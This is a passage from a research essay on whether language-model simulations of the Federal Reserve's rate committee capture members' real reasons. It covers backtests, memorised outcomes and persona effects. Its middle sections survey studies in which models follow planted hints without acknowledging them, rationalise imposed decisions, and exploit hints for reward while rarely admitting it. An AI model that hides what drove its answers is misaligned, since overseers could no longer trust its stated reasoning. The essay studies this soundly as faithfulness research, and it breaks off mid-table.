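| Full simulation | 8.3 basis points | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| Same opinions combined by a mechanical voting model | 7.5 basis points | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Assume no change | 12.6 basis points | 66.1% | 0% |
| Taylor rule, a formula that sets rates from economic data | 39.6 basis points | 28.4% | 66.2% |

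The simulation correctly identified 39 of 40 increases, 29 of 34 cuts and 130 of 144 holds. These 218 decisions are a much more demanding test than *MiniFed*'s eight meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair also tested whether GPT-4o had memorised the outcomes, and concluded that memory did not explain the accuracy.

Some meetings were easy to predict. Between 2010 and 2015, the Fed kept rates near zero at almost every meeting, and the simulation got the direction of the rate decision right at all 47. From 2023 to 2026, it got the direction right 78.3 per cent of the time. Its largest errors came at meetings with unusually big moves, such as the emergency cut of March 2020. In 2022, when the Fed was raising rates by three-quarters of a point at a time, the simulation typically raised them by half a point.

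The accuracy also depends on the reset. Kazinnik and Sinclair's slides describe a harder test, in which each simulated decision became the starting point for the next meeting. Errors built up over time and spiked when the Fed changed course. For most of the period, the simulation was still more accurate than a Taylor rule or the mechanical voting model.

Changes to the design may have helped too. The March 2026 version of the simulation got the direction right at 77.2 per cent of 215 meetings, compared with 90.8 per cent for the July version. A redesign can improve a simulation, but developing it against the same past meetings can also fit it to those meetings. Forecasts of future meetings avoid this problem, but there are very few so far. On 10 April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts of a cut in April and an increase in June, and the Fed held rates both times. The later version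 gets both meetings right, but only in hindsight. Before the July meeting, it forecast a rate of 3.583 per cent, which correctly implied a hold.

### What the discussion adds

The mechanical voting model in the table starts from the same private opinions as the full simulation but leaves out the conversation. It takes the median opinion as the proposal, and each member accepts any proposal close enough to their own view. The software repeats this 10,000 times with random variation and takes the median result. Its average error was slightly smaller than the full simulation's. In a separate test, Kazinnik and Sinclair removed the discussion from their own system, and the error fell from 8.3 to 8.0 basis points.

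They conclude that most of the accuracy comes from the members' private opinions, and that discussion produces agreement rather than better forecasts. On a sample of 60 meetings, removing either the round on the economy or the chair's opening description raised dissent by about 40 per cent. Dissent was rare to begin with, so the absolute change was small. For example, if 6 per cent of votes were dissents at first, a 40 per cent increase would bring the share to 8.4 per cent.

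Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent to make the overall dissent rate match the historical 4 to 8 per cent, so that match is not evidence that the simulation is realistic. The increase in agreement after discussion is more informative because they did not set it in advance, but it shows only how these simulated members behave. The real committee might also agree more after discussion for other reasons, such as the consequences of opposing the chair.

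If the simulation predicts rates equally well without the speeches, its accuracy is not evidence that the speeches contain the right arguments. The accuracy comes from the private opinions, and Kazinnik and Sinclair ask for the rate before the reasoning in the prompt they publish for that step.

### The simulated arguments and the record

Kazinnik and Sinclair say their results suggest that the simulation reproduces both how members argue and how real policy behaves. The backtest supports the claim about policy, but they offer no comparable test of the simulated members' language, even though transcripts exist for about four in five of the meetings.

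Two of Kazinnik and Sinclair's analyses come close to testing whether simulated members' reasons match real ones. The first compares the range of members' preferred rates, which was 45 basis points at one simulated meeting and between 13 and 100 in historical records from the 1970s. This makes the amount of disagreement believable but doesn't show what the disagreement was about. In the second, a language model rated 120 simulated committee statements from dovish to hawkish. Kazinnik and Sinclair used the ratings to compare simulated scenarios with each other and did not rate the real statements.

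The few arguments they publish allow some rough checks. The October 2025 draft simulates the July 2025 meeting. The simulated Fed governor Christopher Waller warns of what could happen "if we allow inflation to spiral further", and the committee is unanimous. At the real meeting, Waller and Michelle Bowman dissented in favour of a cut, and Waller argued that price rises caused by tariffs would be temporary. The simulation got Waller's leaning right, since it had him preferring the lowest rate on the committee, but it gave him an argument against lowering rates.

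Some simulated members give their own persona as a reason for their vote. In the April 2026 simulation, Beth Hammack's rationale includes "My hawkish stance, informed by my professional background", and Lisa Cook's includes "My dovish stance". Real members don't defend a vote by saying they are hawks. In a simulated dissent that September, Waller favours a cut and lists "elevated inflation pressures" among the concerns behind it, although high inflation is normally a reason against cutting. The full output may contain better rationales than these isolated examples, but these are the ones the researchers chose to publish.

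At the real July 2026 meeting, Hammack, Lorie Logan and Neel Kashkari all dissented because they wanted higher rates. In the simulations of 2026 that Kazinnik and Sinclair ran from March data, Hammack and Logan were also hawks, but Kashkari was a dove who argued that the oil shock from the conflict with Iran made it more important to support jobs. The simulated Kashkari and Waller dissented most often, in favour of cuts. Inflation turned out much higher than these simulations assumed, so the real Kashkari may have changed his mind as prices rose. A researcher could test that explanation by giving the simulated Kashkari the July data and seeing whether he then argues for an increase.

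A simulated member's reasons can also depend on how the researchers write the persona. In earlier runs, the simulated Kevin Warsh wanted to cut rates to about 3.4 per cent and sided with the doves. In the July version, he wants to hold them at 3.64 per cent because inflation is above target and unemployment is stable. Kazinnik and Sinclair explain that the earlier persona's entry for Warsh's current views was strong enough to force a dovish answer. Their explanation is probably correct, but it means the simulated Warsh's earlier reasons for cutting rates resulted from a formatting choice.

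Errors in a persona matter more in experiments than in the backtest. In an invented scenario with high inflation and rising unemployment, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the twelve members with well-known past hawks in one committee and well-known past doves in another. After four meetings, the two committees' rates were 168 basis points apart. They conclude that appointments matter far more than the choice of chair. This result depends on each persona responding to new conditions as the real person would, but the backtest scores only the committee's rate, not individual votes. The backtest also used biographical personas, and Kazinnik and Sinclair do not list members' own speeches among its inputs. Its accuracy may therefore be weak evidence for the accuracy of personas that rely on speeches.

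### Criticisms from the European Central Bank

Fédéric Holm-Hadulla, an economist at the European Central Bank (ECB), discussed an earlier version of the system at a conference in March 2026. In his slides, *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (Holm-Hadulla, 2026), he noted that accuracy was much lower when the simulation was not reset before each meeting. He also raised two points about the design that are relevant to members' reasons.

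Members of the simulated committees choose only an interest rate. Real committees also decide what to say about future rates, how large their steps should be, and whether to buy or sell bonds. When members choose only a rate, they can be ordered by the rate they prefer, and the middle member's choice will beat any other in a majority vote. The mechanical voting model relies on this result, which economists call the median voter theorem. When a committee decides several things at once, there may be no such winner, because one majority might prefer package A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

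Recording only the rate each member votes for leaves out many of the things that members argue about. When Andrew Bailey and Huw Pill both voted to hold Bank Rate in February 2026, they disagreed about what should happen next. A simulation that records both votes as "3.75 per cent" omits that disagreement. The Fed staff's options in 2018, which *MiniFed* lists, often included two with the same rate but different plans for later changes.

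Holm-Hadulla also points out that all the simulated members receive the same data and reports, so only their personas make them differ. Real members read different sources and talk to different people, and he cites evidence that the choice of source shapes beliefs even among professionals. The July version still gives every member the same economic data, so its members may have to express disagreements about facts as disagreements about priorities. For example, if the real Schmid opposes a cut because businesses in his district report rising costs, a simulated Schmid without those reports can only cite a general dislike of inflation.

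Kazinnik and Sinclair accept some of these limits. In slides for the same conference, they note that the personas use only public information and that results depend somewhat on the prompt and the model. They also say the work is best viewed as a tool for studying how committees behave, "not as a literal model of how policymakers think".

### Other central banks

Research on European central banks has used language models to simulate the public and investors. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) simulates traders who read transcripts of ECB press conferences and forecast market interest rates. A Bank of England paper, *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, simulates households' views of inflation. Takano and colleagues say they would like to extend their debate to the committees of the ECB and the Bank of Japan.

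The Bank of England paper calculates Shapley values, a method that would also suit a simulated committee. These values divide a model's answer among the pieces of information in the prompt. Each piece's value is the average change in the answer when that piece is added to different combinations of the others. The researchers found that GPT, like real households, was especially sensitive to food prices. Applied to a simulated Bailey, the method could show how much of his vote came from the wage figures, the previous minutes or the description of his views. A researcher could then check whether the rationale cited the information that most affected the vote.

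### What accurate votes say about reasons

A simulated member's accurate votes can be evidence that its rationale matches the real member's reasons. If the rationale were wrong, the simulated member should eventually vote differently from the real one, so a long record of correct votes makes a wrong rationale less likely. This holds only if the simulated member votes because of the reasons in its rationale, and if the right and wrong reasons would lead to different votes at some of the meetings tested.

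Correctly predicting the committee's rate is weak evidence that a simulation has captured any one member's reasons, because many combinations of individual views produce the same rate. A simulated committee with one member too hawkish and another too dovish may still have the right median.

Individual votes are more informative, but mainly when members dissent. In the transcripts that Laarits and colleagues studied, only 6.9 per cent of votes were dissents. A simulation in which every member voted for the real committee's decision would match about 93 per cent of individual votes without any information about how members think. Researchers should report separately how many real dissents a simulation predicts, in which direction, and how many it predicts that did not occur.

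A simulated committee member can give the right reason and still vote wrongly. When Kazinnik and Sinclair's committee raised rates by half a point in 2022 and the Fed raised them by three-quarters, the simulated members may well have named the right reason, high inflation, but given it too little weight. A score based only on votes would not distinguish that error from a misunderstanding of the economy.

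Researchers could test this directly with existing material. *FOMC In Silico* produces a speech for each member, and the transcripts for 2018 to 2020, which were published after GPT-4o's training data ends, contain the real speeches. Researchers could code the reasons in both and, as the shuffled control, compare each simulated speech with the real speeches of colleagues who voted the same way. They would need to exclude any transcript of the meeting from the personas and run the simulation a second time without the discussion. If the simulated members' private opinions matched the real members' reasons as closely as the simulated speeches did, the simulated debate would not be improving the reasons, just as it does not improve the forecasts.

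## Post-hoc rationalisation and how it is detected

Even if a simulated committee member gives exactly the reasons recorded for the real member in the transcript, the model could have settled on the vote first and found the reasons afterwards. To find out, researchers have to control what the model knows, or interfere with its reasoning, and see what changes.

### What counts as rationalisation

Post-hoc rationalisation means justifying a decision with reasons that did not determine it. For example, a rate-setter might vote to keep interest rates unchanged out of loyalty to the chair but cite wage growth as the reason. They would have voted the same way however fast wages were growing.

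Rationalisation differs from both error and lying. If the member relied on a wage figure that later proved wrong, a rationale citing that figure still gives the real reason for the vote. A member who lies knows that loyalty settled the vote and hides it, whereas people who rationalise often believe what they say. Tests on models can show that a rationale does not match the cause of a decision, but not that the model intended to deceive.

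A justification written after the vote can also be honest, as Schmid's may have been. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model generates it after the conclusion is established, and note that such reasoning may still be faithful. A press officer who argues that a decision was right, without claiming to know why anyone voted for it, is not rationalising.

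*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates post-hoc reasoning from what it calls spurious reasoning chains, in which the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. A simulated member who says that inflation is rising and therefore votes for a cut may be defending a vote that the persona had already determined, or may have given reasons unconnected to the vote. Checking the logic of the text would catch both faults but not distinguish between them.

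### Planting a cue

In the best-known test, a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful rationale should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added misleading features to the prompt, such as a positional pattern in the answers or an answer attributed to an authority. Models followed these cues. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), the models never mentioned the order of the options in their reasoning and instead defended whichever answer they had picked.

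In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Young reports that the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had affected the answer, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length does not show how faithful the reasoning is. In a further experiment, models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

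Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent), followed by hints that flattered the user's opinion (53.9 per cent). A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

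These figures rule out any general claim that models hide what influenced them. They are also rough, because three methods of classifying the 10,276 responses behind them gave noticeably different totals. How often models acknowledge hints also depends greatly on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

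In Young's keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most things. Either way, this may be Young's most useful finding for simulated committees, because a researcher who saves only a simulated member's speech and discards the reasoning before it could lose the best evidence of what influenced the vote.

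The test is limited to the cues that researchers think to plant. It also tends to give a model credit for any mention of the cue, even if the model writes "the user suggests B, but I will work it out independently" and then chooses B because of the suggestion.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer. They cut each chain of thought off after every sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the model gives its final answer after two sentences and at every later cut, the remaining sentences did not change it. The reasoning strongly affected the answer on some tasks and had little effect on others. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

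More recent studies also look inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read the coming answer from the model's internal numbers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares probes and forced early answers with a monitor, which sees only the text written so far and looks for an indicated answer. Goodfire's summary of *Reasoning Theater* defines the difference between them as performativity:

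performativity at step t = accuracy of the probe or forced answer at t − accuracy of the monitor at t

A high score means the answer is available inside the model before it appears in the text. On MMLU, a set of general exam questions, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually, so the reasoning seemed to help produce the answer.

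*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) similarly reports that models often settled on an answer early, never changed it in many examples, and wrote much of their reasoning after the last change.

Studies disagree about how often models have an answer before they reason. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models that eventually got a question right had the right answer after the first step less than 5 per cent of the time. The paper also identifies a flaw in tests that give a model a finished chain of thought with errors inserted. Models tended to copy the answer stated in the text instead of retracing the steps, which could wrongly suggest that reasoning doesn't affect their answers. The disagreement over early answers probably comes mostly from differences between tasks, since a model can't know the result of a long calculation before doing it.

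A vote on interest rates looks more like the easy case. There are only a few options, most meetings end in a hold, and the persona indicates which way the member leans. A researcher could test this by stopping a simulated Jeffrey Schmid after each sentence of the rationale, asking for the vote, and repeating the process many times. It would not be surprising if the vote were fixed from the first sentence.

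That result would still not prove rationalisation, because the inflation figure in the briefing could have determined the vote before the model wrote anything. Truncation can show only that the written argument did not produce the vote. It cannot be used on the opening views in *FOMC In Silico*, where the model gives the rate before its reasoning.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) came closer to observing rationalisation directly. The models had to decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. A probe could often predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered the internal numbers that encoded the decision, which reversed it in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. When the decision flipped, the reasoning often justified the new choice instead of resisting it.

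In those cases the researchers knew what had settled the decision because they had imposed it themselves. The experiment shows only that a model can write reasons for a choice imposed from outside, much as people did in the choice-blindness experiments. It doesn't show how often a model does this when nobody interferes.

### Asking the question both ways round

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for rationalisation without planting a biasing cue in the prompt. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction, and comparing the two explanations can show how the model reached it.

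One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, often citing India's location in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, its rationale was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable on its own, but a model that relied on either would have applied it to both questions.

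The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across that whole group of questions, and the errors went in that direction.

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
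| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the better ones already made this mistake very rarely. Unfortunately, *MiniFed*, the hawk-and-dove debate by Takano and colleagues, and Helm and Dassori's personas all use the worst-performing model.

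Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, and that the model might then reason faithfully from those facts to a different answer. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because the errors were so systematic and partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began. They also describe their test as a necessary condition for faithfulness, so a model that passes it may still be unfaithful in other ways.

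The test would be easy to run on a simulated committee. A researcher could ask a simulated Austan Goolsbee whether holding is better than cutting, then ask in a new session whether cutting is better than holding. Suppose the simulation said no both times, first because missing data calls for patience and then because policy must look beyond gaps in the data. A tendency to say no would explain both answers, but the missing data would not.

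### Withheld votes, false votes and narrators

Simulating a real person allows another test, because the researcher controls whether the model is given that person's vote. Wang suggests withholding, swapping or changing the outcome, and comparing the model's account with reasons from a narrator who already has the decision. For a committee vote, this gives three versions of the task, all with the same persona and economic briefing.

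| Version | What the prompt says about the vote | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Nothing | Vote and give reasons |
| Narrator | The member's real vote | Justify it |
| Misinformed narrator | The opposite vote | Justify it |

Suppose the forecaster correctly predicts Schmid's vote to hold in December 2025, and its reasons overlap with the real Schmid's by 0.40. If the narrator also scores 0.40, the match is no evidence that those reasons led the forecaster to its prediction, because anyone who knew the vote and the briefing could have written reasons that match as well. The comparison should include only votes that the forecaster got right, since the narrator would have an unfair advantage on the others.

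Even then, the forecaster is unlikely to do better than the narrator, because the narrator has all the forecaster's information and also knows the answer. A fairer test would use each set of reasons to predict how the forecaster votes when the briefing changes. Reasons that drove the forecaster's vote should predict its other votes better than the narrator's reasons do. But the narrator's reasons would probably be hard to beat, since Mayne and colleagues found that explanations borrowed from other models were almost as useful as a model's own.

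In the misinformed narrator test, the model is told that Schmid voted to cut, when Schmid actually voted to hold. If the model argues for the cut as convincingly as it does for the hold, then its convincing case for the hold is poor evidence of why Schmid held. If it keeps bringing up Schmid's actual arguments against cutting, it may have seen them in training, though it may also have taken them from the persona.

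Some developers use narrators on purpose. When they have a good answer but no record of the reasoning behind it, they ask a model to write reasoning that leads to the answer, then train other models on that reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tests ways to make such reasoning depend less on the answer. It starts from 10,000 user queries with finished answers and measures how strongly the answer anchors the reasoning, including its wording. Researchers could apply these measures to simulated members. If a forecaster's speech were anchored to its vote as strongly as a narrator's, that would suggest the vote came first.

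### Remembered votes

A forecasting model may know the outcome even if the prompt doesn't supply it. Ludwig and colleagues, in *Large Language Models* (2024), show that a model's average error on past data measures its true predictive ability only if there is no training leakage, which is overlap between the model's training text and the researcher's test data. Almost no backtest on famous public decisions meets that condition.

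The leakage can matter in practice. A paper by Alam and colleagues on ChatGPT's inflation forecasts is on the programme for *Large Language Models in Macroeconomics*, an American Economic Association conference session due in January 2027. The forecasts matched standard methods when the researchers asked about the past, but were largely inaccurate and out of date when the researchers collected them in real time.

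To test their model's memory, Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o what the Fed had decided at each meeting, without giving it any economic data. It stated the rate change correctly for 97.2 per cent of meetings. They then compared the simulation's errors before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ends. The average error was 8.2 basis points over the 196 earlier meetings and 9.1 over the 22 later ones, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

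The 97.2 per cent figure corresponds to 212 of all 218 meetings, so the model must have been right about at least 16 of the 22 that took place after its training data ended. It could have done this without having learned their outcomes. The Fed left rates alone at exactly 16 of those 22 meetings and cut at the other six, so a model that recalled every earlier decision perfectly and answered "no change" for every later one would score 212. If the model had instead learned some later outcomes, the comparison before and after October 2023 would mean little. Kazinnik and Sinclair do not give separate recall figures for the two periods.

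Twenty-two meetings are also too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The reported test statistic (t = 0.4) implies a standard error of a little over 2 basis points. The true average error could therefore be about 5 basis points higher after the cutoff than before it, an increase of more than 50%.

Their other argument is that nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcomes the model could recall, such as the emergency cut of March 2020. This is good evidence that the simulation did not simply reproduce the outcomes it could recall. It is weaker evidence that recall had no influence, because at most of these meetings the simulation moved rates in the right direction but not far enough. Recall could produce the same errors if it shifted the simulation towards a cut without reproducing the cut's full size.

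The simulation forecast the correct direction at 18 of the 23 most recent meetings (78 per cent), compared with 180 of the 195 before them (92 per cent). This drop is not clear evidence that the earlier forecasts relied on memorised outcomes, because accuracy was just as low between 2015 and 2019, when memorised outcomes were also available to the simulation. Meetings near turning points may instead be harder to forecast.

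Hou and colleagues rely more on argument, saying that *FedSight AI* limits leakage by emphasising "institutional reasoning" over recall. They note that agents prompted to reason in this way beat models relying on what they had learned in training. This does not rule out leakage, because better prompting could also help a model use what it remembers. The meeting dates support them more strongly. If their version of GPT-4o has the same October 2023 cutoff, ten of their 16 meetings came after it.

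Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that models still recalled economic figures when told not to use information from after a set date. Removing names and dates did not prevent recall either, because the models could work them out from very little context. The models showed no recall of events after their training cutoff.

Researchers also need a better baseline than chance. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2 per cent that quarter. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5, but models trained only on text from before the outcomes scored up to 0.64, presumably because they had learned which sorts of dates tend to go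 with growth. Seven ordinary open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them clearly beat a series of models that could not have known the answers.

The researchers found it much harder to establish whether that memory improved forecasts. With 150 forecasts, they could reliably detect an improvement only if it cut the error by roughly 9 to 13 per cent, and every improvement they found was smaller. They recommend testing memory directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. By that standard, the recall question is the more informative half of Kazinnik and Sinclair's check, and it showed that the model could recall the outcomes.

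### Remembered arguments

Even if the simulation's accuracy did not depend on memory, the simulated members could still be repeating remembered arguments. Kazinnik and Sinclair asked the model to recall rate changes, but not what anyone had said. Their comparison before and after October 2023 measures errors in basis points, so it would not detect whether a simulated member had predicted the wrong rate and justified it with a sentence from a real press conference.

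Models may absorb officials' arguments especially easily, because officials publish them as text and news reports repeat them. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for distinctive 14-word passages from FOMC documents. Among documents released up to 2022, they found passages from 183 of 189 statements but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. This doesn't show what was in GPT-4o's training data, and some passages may come from newspapers quoting the documents. But a model with similar training data would have been trained on the committee's official reasons far more often than on the detailed discussion in the minutes.

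A study of those minutes suggests that models' familiarity with a text can inflate their performance on reasons as well as votes. In *Using Generative AI Models to Understand FOMC Monetary Policy Discussions* (2024), Dunn, Meade and colleagues tested whether off-the-shelf models could identify the topics of the committee's policy discussions. In *Teaching to the Test* (2025), they compared the models' labels with those of human experts on minutes the models could not have seen, and reported that some models did worse on the new text but others did better. The abstract of their paper for the American Economic Association session, however, reports that models labelled text from before 2025 extremely well but did substantially worse on truly new text. The researchers attribute part of the earlier success to leakage.

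Memory may explain only part of the difference, since the 2025 minutes may also have been harder to label if they covered less familiar topics. The mixed earlier results are another reason for caution. Still, labelling topics is easier than reconstructing an argument, and the model has the text in its input while it labels. If memory helps even with labelling, it probably also helps a simulated member produce the right reasons.

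Researchers could test whether a model is recalling published reasons by adapting Kazinnik and Sinclair's recall question to arguments. Before running the simulation, they would give the model only a member's name and a date and ask why that member voted as they did. If the model could already list Christopher Waller's reasons for dissenting in July 2025, finding the same reasons in a simulated Waller's speech would show very little. They could also check whether simulated and real reasons overlap more for statements published before the training cutoff than for those published after it. For transcripts, the relevant date is when the Fed released them.

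### Reasons supplied by the persona

Testing a model on meetings held after its training cutoff does not stop it from copying the real reasons if the prompt contains them, as personas like those in *FOMC In Silico* often do. If a speech in the persona explains why the member opposes a rate cut, the model can give the right reason at the next meeting by paraphrasing the speech.

A persona can fairly include a member's earlier speeches, because any human forecaster would read them. Including documents from after the vote is leakage. Schmid's January 2026 speech, for instance, explains his December dissent, so a persona that included it would contain the answer. Even with legitimate documents, it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. A researcher could check by scoring the persona text itself against the member's stated reasons. If the persona already contains two of Schmid's three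 reasons and the generated rationale contains the same two, the model has added no reasons of its own.

Personas can also determine the vote whatever the economic data. In member-level results that seem to come from earlier runs of *FOMC In Silico*, the simulated Waller recommended a rate of 3.38 per cent every time, both in a calm scenario where oil prices fell steadily through the year and in one where a ceasefire with Iran collapsed, oil averaged $127 a barrel and inflation rose. The simulated Warsh moved from 3.38 per cent in the calm scenario to an average of about 3.75 per cent in the other.

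A real policymaker could have good reasons to look past an oil shock, so an unchanged rate does not prove that the data were irrelevant. But a recommendation that never changed across so many runs and different conditions looks much more like a product of the persona. If so, any rationale that attributed it to that month's figures would be a rationalisation.

Some of the published rationales are more candid. The simulated Beth Hammack begins, "Before seeing today's data, I expected to recommend a rate hike", and the simulated Waller and Warsh open in much the same way. This may be quite an accurate description of the simulation, which puts the persona before the data.

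### A president's demand as a planted cause

Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiment, in which a President demands a rate cut, is structured like a planted-cue test, although they designed it to study institutions. In both the private and public versions, the software pulled the chair's proposal towards the President's figure of 2.625 per cent. The other members learned of the demand only in the public version. The researchers used five strengths of pull, from none to complete, and ran each case five times.

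Private pressure had no detectable effect, because the members voted down proposals that were too low and the committee fell back on its median preference. Public pressure, which added no economic information, had an effect of 9.7 basis points (standard error 1.9). Two other wordings produced similar effects, so the result does not depend on one phrase.

Most of the effect appeared when the chair was also proposing a lower rate. With no pull on the chair's proposal, the difference was only 2.6 basis points. But whenever there was any pull, the final rate was the median of the members' own positions, so the announcement must have changed what at least some of them recommended.

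The President's demand doesn't seem to have persuaded the committee members that the President was right. When the President demanded an increase of 100 basis points instead, the committee moved up by 11.5 basis points. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that a public demand acts as a focal point around which members coordinate. Alternatively, the model may simply drift towards any prominent number in its prompt. Running the experiment with the same figure from a source that no central banker would heed, such as an anonymous online poll, would help separate these explanations.

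This is an unusually good opportunity to study rationales, because the researchers know that the demand affected the outcome. But they do not report whether the members' statements mention the demand.

Statements that discussed only inflation and jobs would omit a known cause, but their reasons could still be partly right. The economic data could explain why the committee settled near 3.7 per cent rather than near 2.6. The rationalisation would be presenting the data as the whole explanation for the lower rate.

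A simple search for the word "President" would count members' statements as faithful even if they mentioned the demand only to reject it. But a member who says the Fed must ignore political pressure, and then recommends a lower rate because of that pressure, gives a more misleading account than one who never mentions it. If members openly cited the demand as a reason to cut, their statements would be faithful to the model but unlike anything a real central banker would say on record.

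A researcher would therefore have to code whether each statement presents the demand as a reason for a lower rate, a reason against one, or neither. The most informative statements would come from the members whose average recommendation fell furthest between the private and public runs. A researcher can infer little about any one member from an effect of 10 basis points on the committee's median, and some of the twelve may not have moved.

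## When a rationale counts as an explanation of a human decision

A simulated committee member can vote correctly, argue well and give the same reasons as the real member without explaining why the real member voted that way. In May 2026, Wang described what else researchers would need to show and argued that language models should not yet get credit for explaining human decisions.

### Wang's argument

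The argument has three premises:

1. Predicting a choice, producing a rationale for it and explaining it are different claims that need different evidence.
2. The evidence researchers usually offer supports the first two claims, but does not separate an explanation from a rationalisation.
3. A model should get credit for the strongest claim its evidence supports, and no more.

According to Wang, an account explains a decision only if there is good evidence that it tracks whatever "generated, constrained, or causally shaped" the decision. One program could predict people's choices from correlations, and another could write a persuasive defence of each prediction. Together they would satisfy the first two claims without explaining why people chose as they did.

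Research on Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, supports the first premise. Centaur predicts such choices very well, which *Not Even Wrong* (2025) finds unsurprising because the training data contain the statistical links between what people saw and how they responded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) found that another language model, Llama Maverick, predicted choices almost as well. On one task, every language model in the main comparison also beat a standard psychological model. When several systems fit the same choices about equally well, the fit cannot show which of them, if any, works the way people do.

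The second premise needs an addition for public decision makers, because Wang's three claims leave out a fourth, that a rationale matches the reasons a person put on record. This claim is stronger than saying the rationale is plausible, but weaker than saying it explains the decision. Researchers can settle it by checking the record, so it is the easiest of the stronger claims to test.

Few people would dispute the third premise as a general rule. Wang accepts that accurate predictions are valuable in themselves and that a rationale can help a reader understand or contest a decision. The disagreement is about whether an accurate prediction and a psychologically plausible rationale together explain a decision, and so about the second premise.

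### Four requirements for the stronger claim

Wang's first requirement is that an account name its target, the thing it is supposed to be right about. The target might be a rule the person followed, the information they used, the order in which they considered it, the way someone had framed the choice, or a preference such as a strong dislike of losses. "She was worried about inflation" could refer to several of these, so almost any later evidence would seem to confirm it.

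The second is to rule out mere rationalisers. These include a writer who already knows the decision, a program that repeats textbook theories, and a program that developers selected because judges liked its prose. If any of them would do as well on the same test, the test cannot distinguish explanation from rationalisation. Wang asks researchers to rule out only the rivals that their own design makes likely, so that a sceptic cannot keep inventing new ones indefinitely.

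Third, the test has to fit the target. Eye movements can help show which information a person attended to, but they can't be used to study a policy decision through archives. For archival cases, Wang suggests natural experiments, changes over time, predictions fixed in advance, and negative controls, which are cases where the supposed cause should make no difference. Wang sets no threshold for passing any of these, so researchers could still disagree about whether a study had met the standard.

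The last requirement is to limit the scope of the claim. A good account of how students choose between gambles supports a claim about those students and gambles, not about decisions in general.

### A model trained to reason about gambles

The best evidence against the second premise comes from a study that Wang also discusses. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to predict what share of people would choose each of two options. In one problem, option A paid $27 for certain, while option B paid $25 with a 90 per cent chance and $92 with a 10 per cent chance. They prompted the model to reason step by step, as a psychological theorist, before predicting.

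In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. Here the model wrote 12 answers to each problem. If q is the share it predicted for option B and p is the share of people who really chose B, the main reward was

reward = 1 − |q − p|

If 71 per cent of people chose B and the model predicted 60 per cent, it earned a reward of 0.89. It also earned a smaller bonus for putting its reasoning before the prediction. The reward did not depend on whether the reasons were correct.

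Zhu and colleagues trained the model on 13,102 problems and tested it on 1,462 others. They also swapped reasoning between models by deleting the formatted prediction at the end and having the other model finish the answer. Below, "typical error" means the root mean squared error.

| Model making the prediction | Reasoning it used | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Its own | 0.0694 | 26 points |
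| Trained to reason | Its own | 0.0148 | 12 points |
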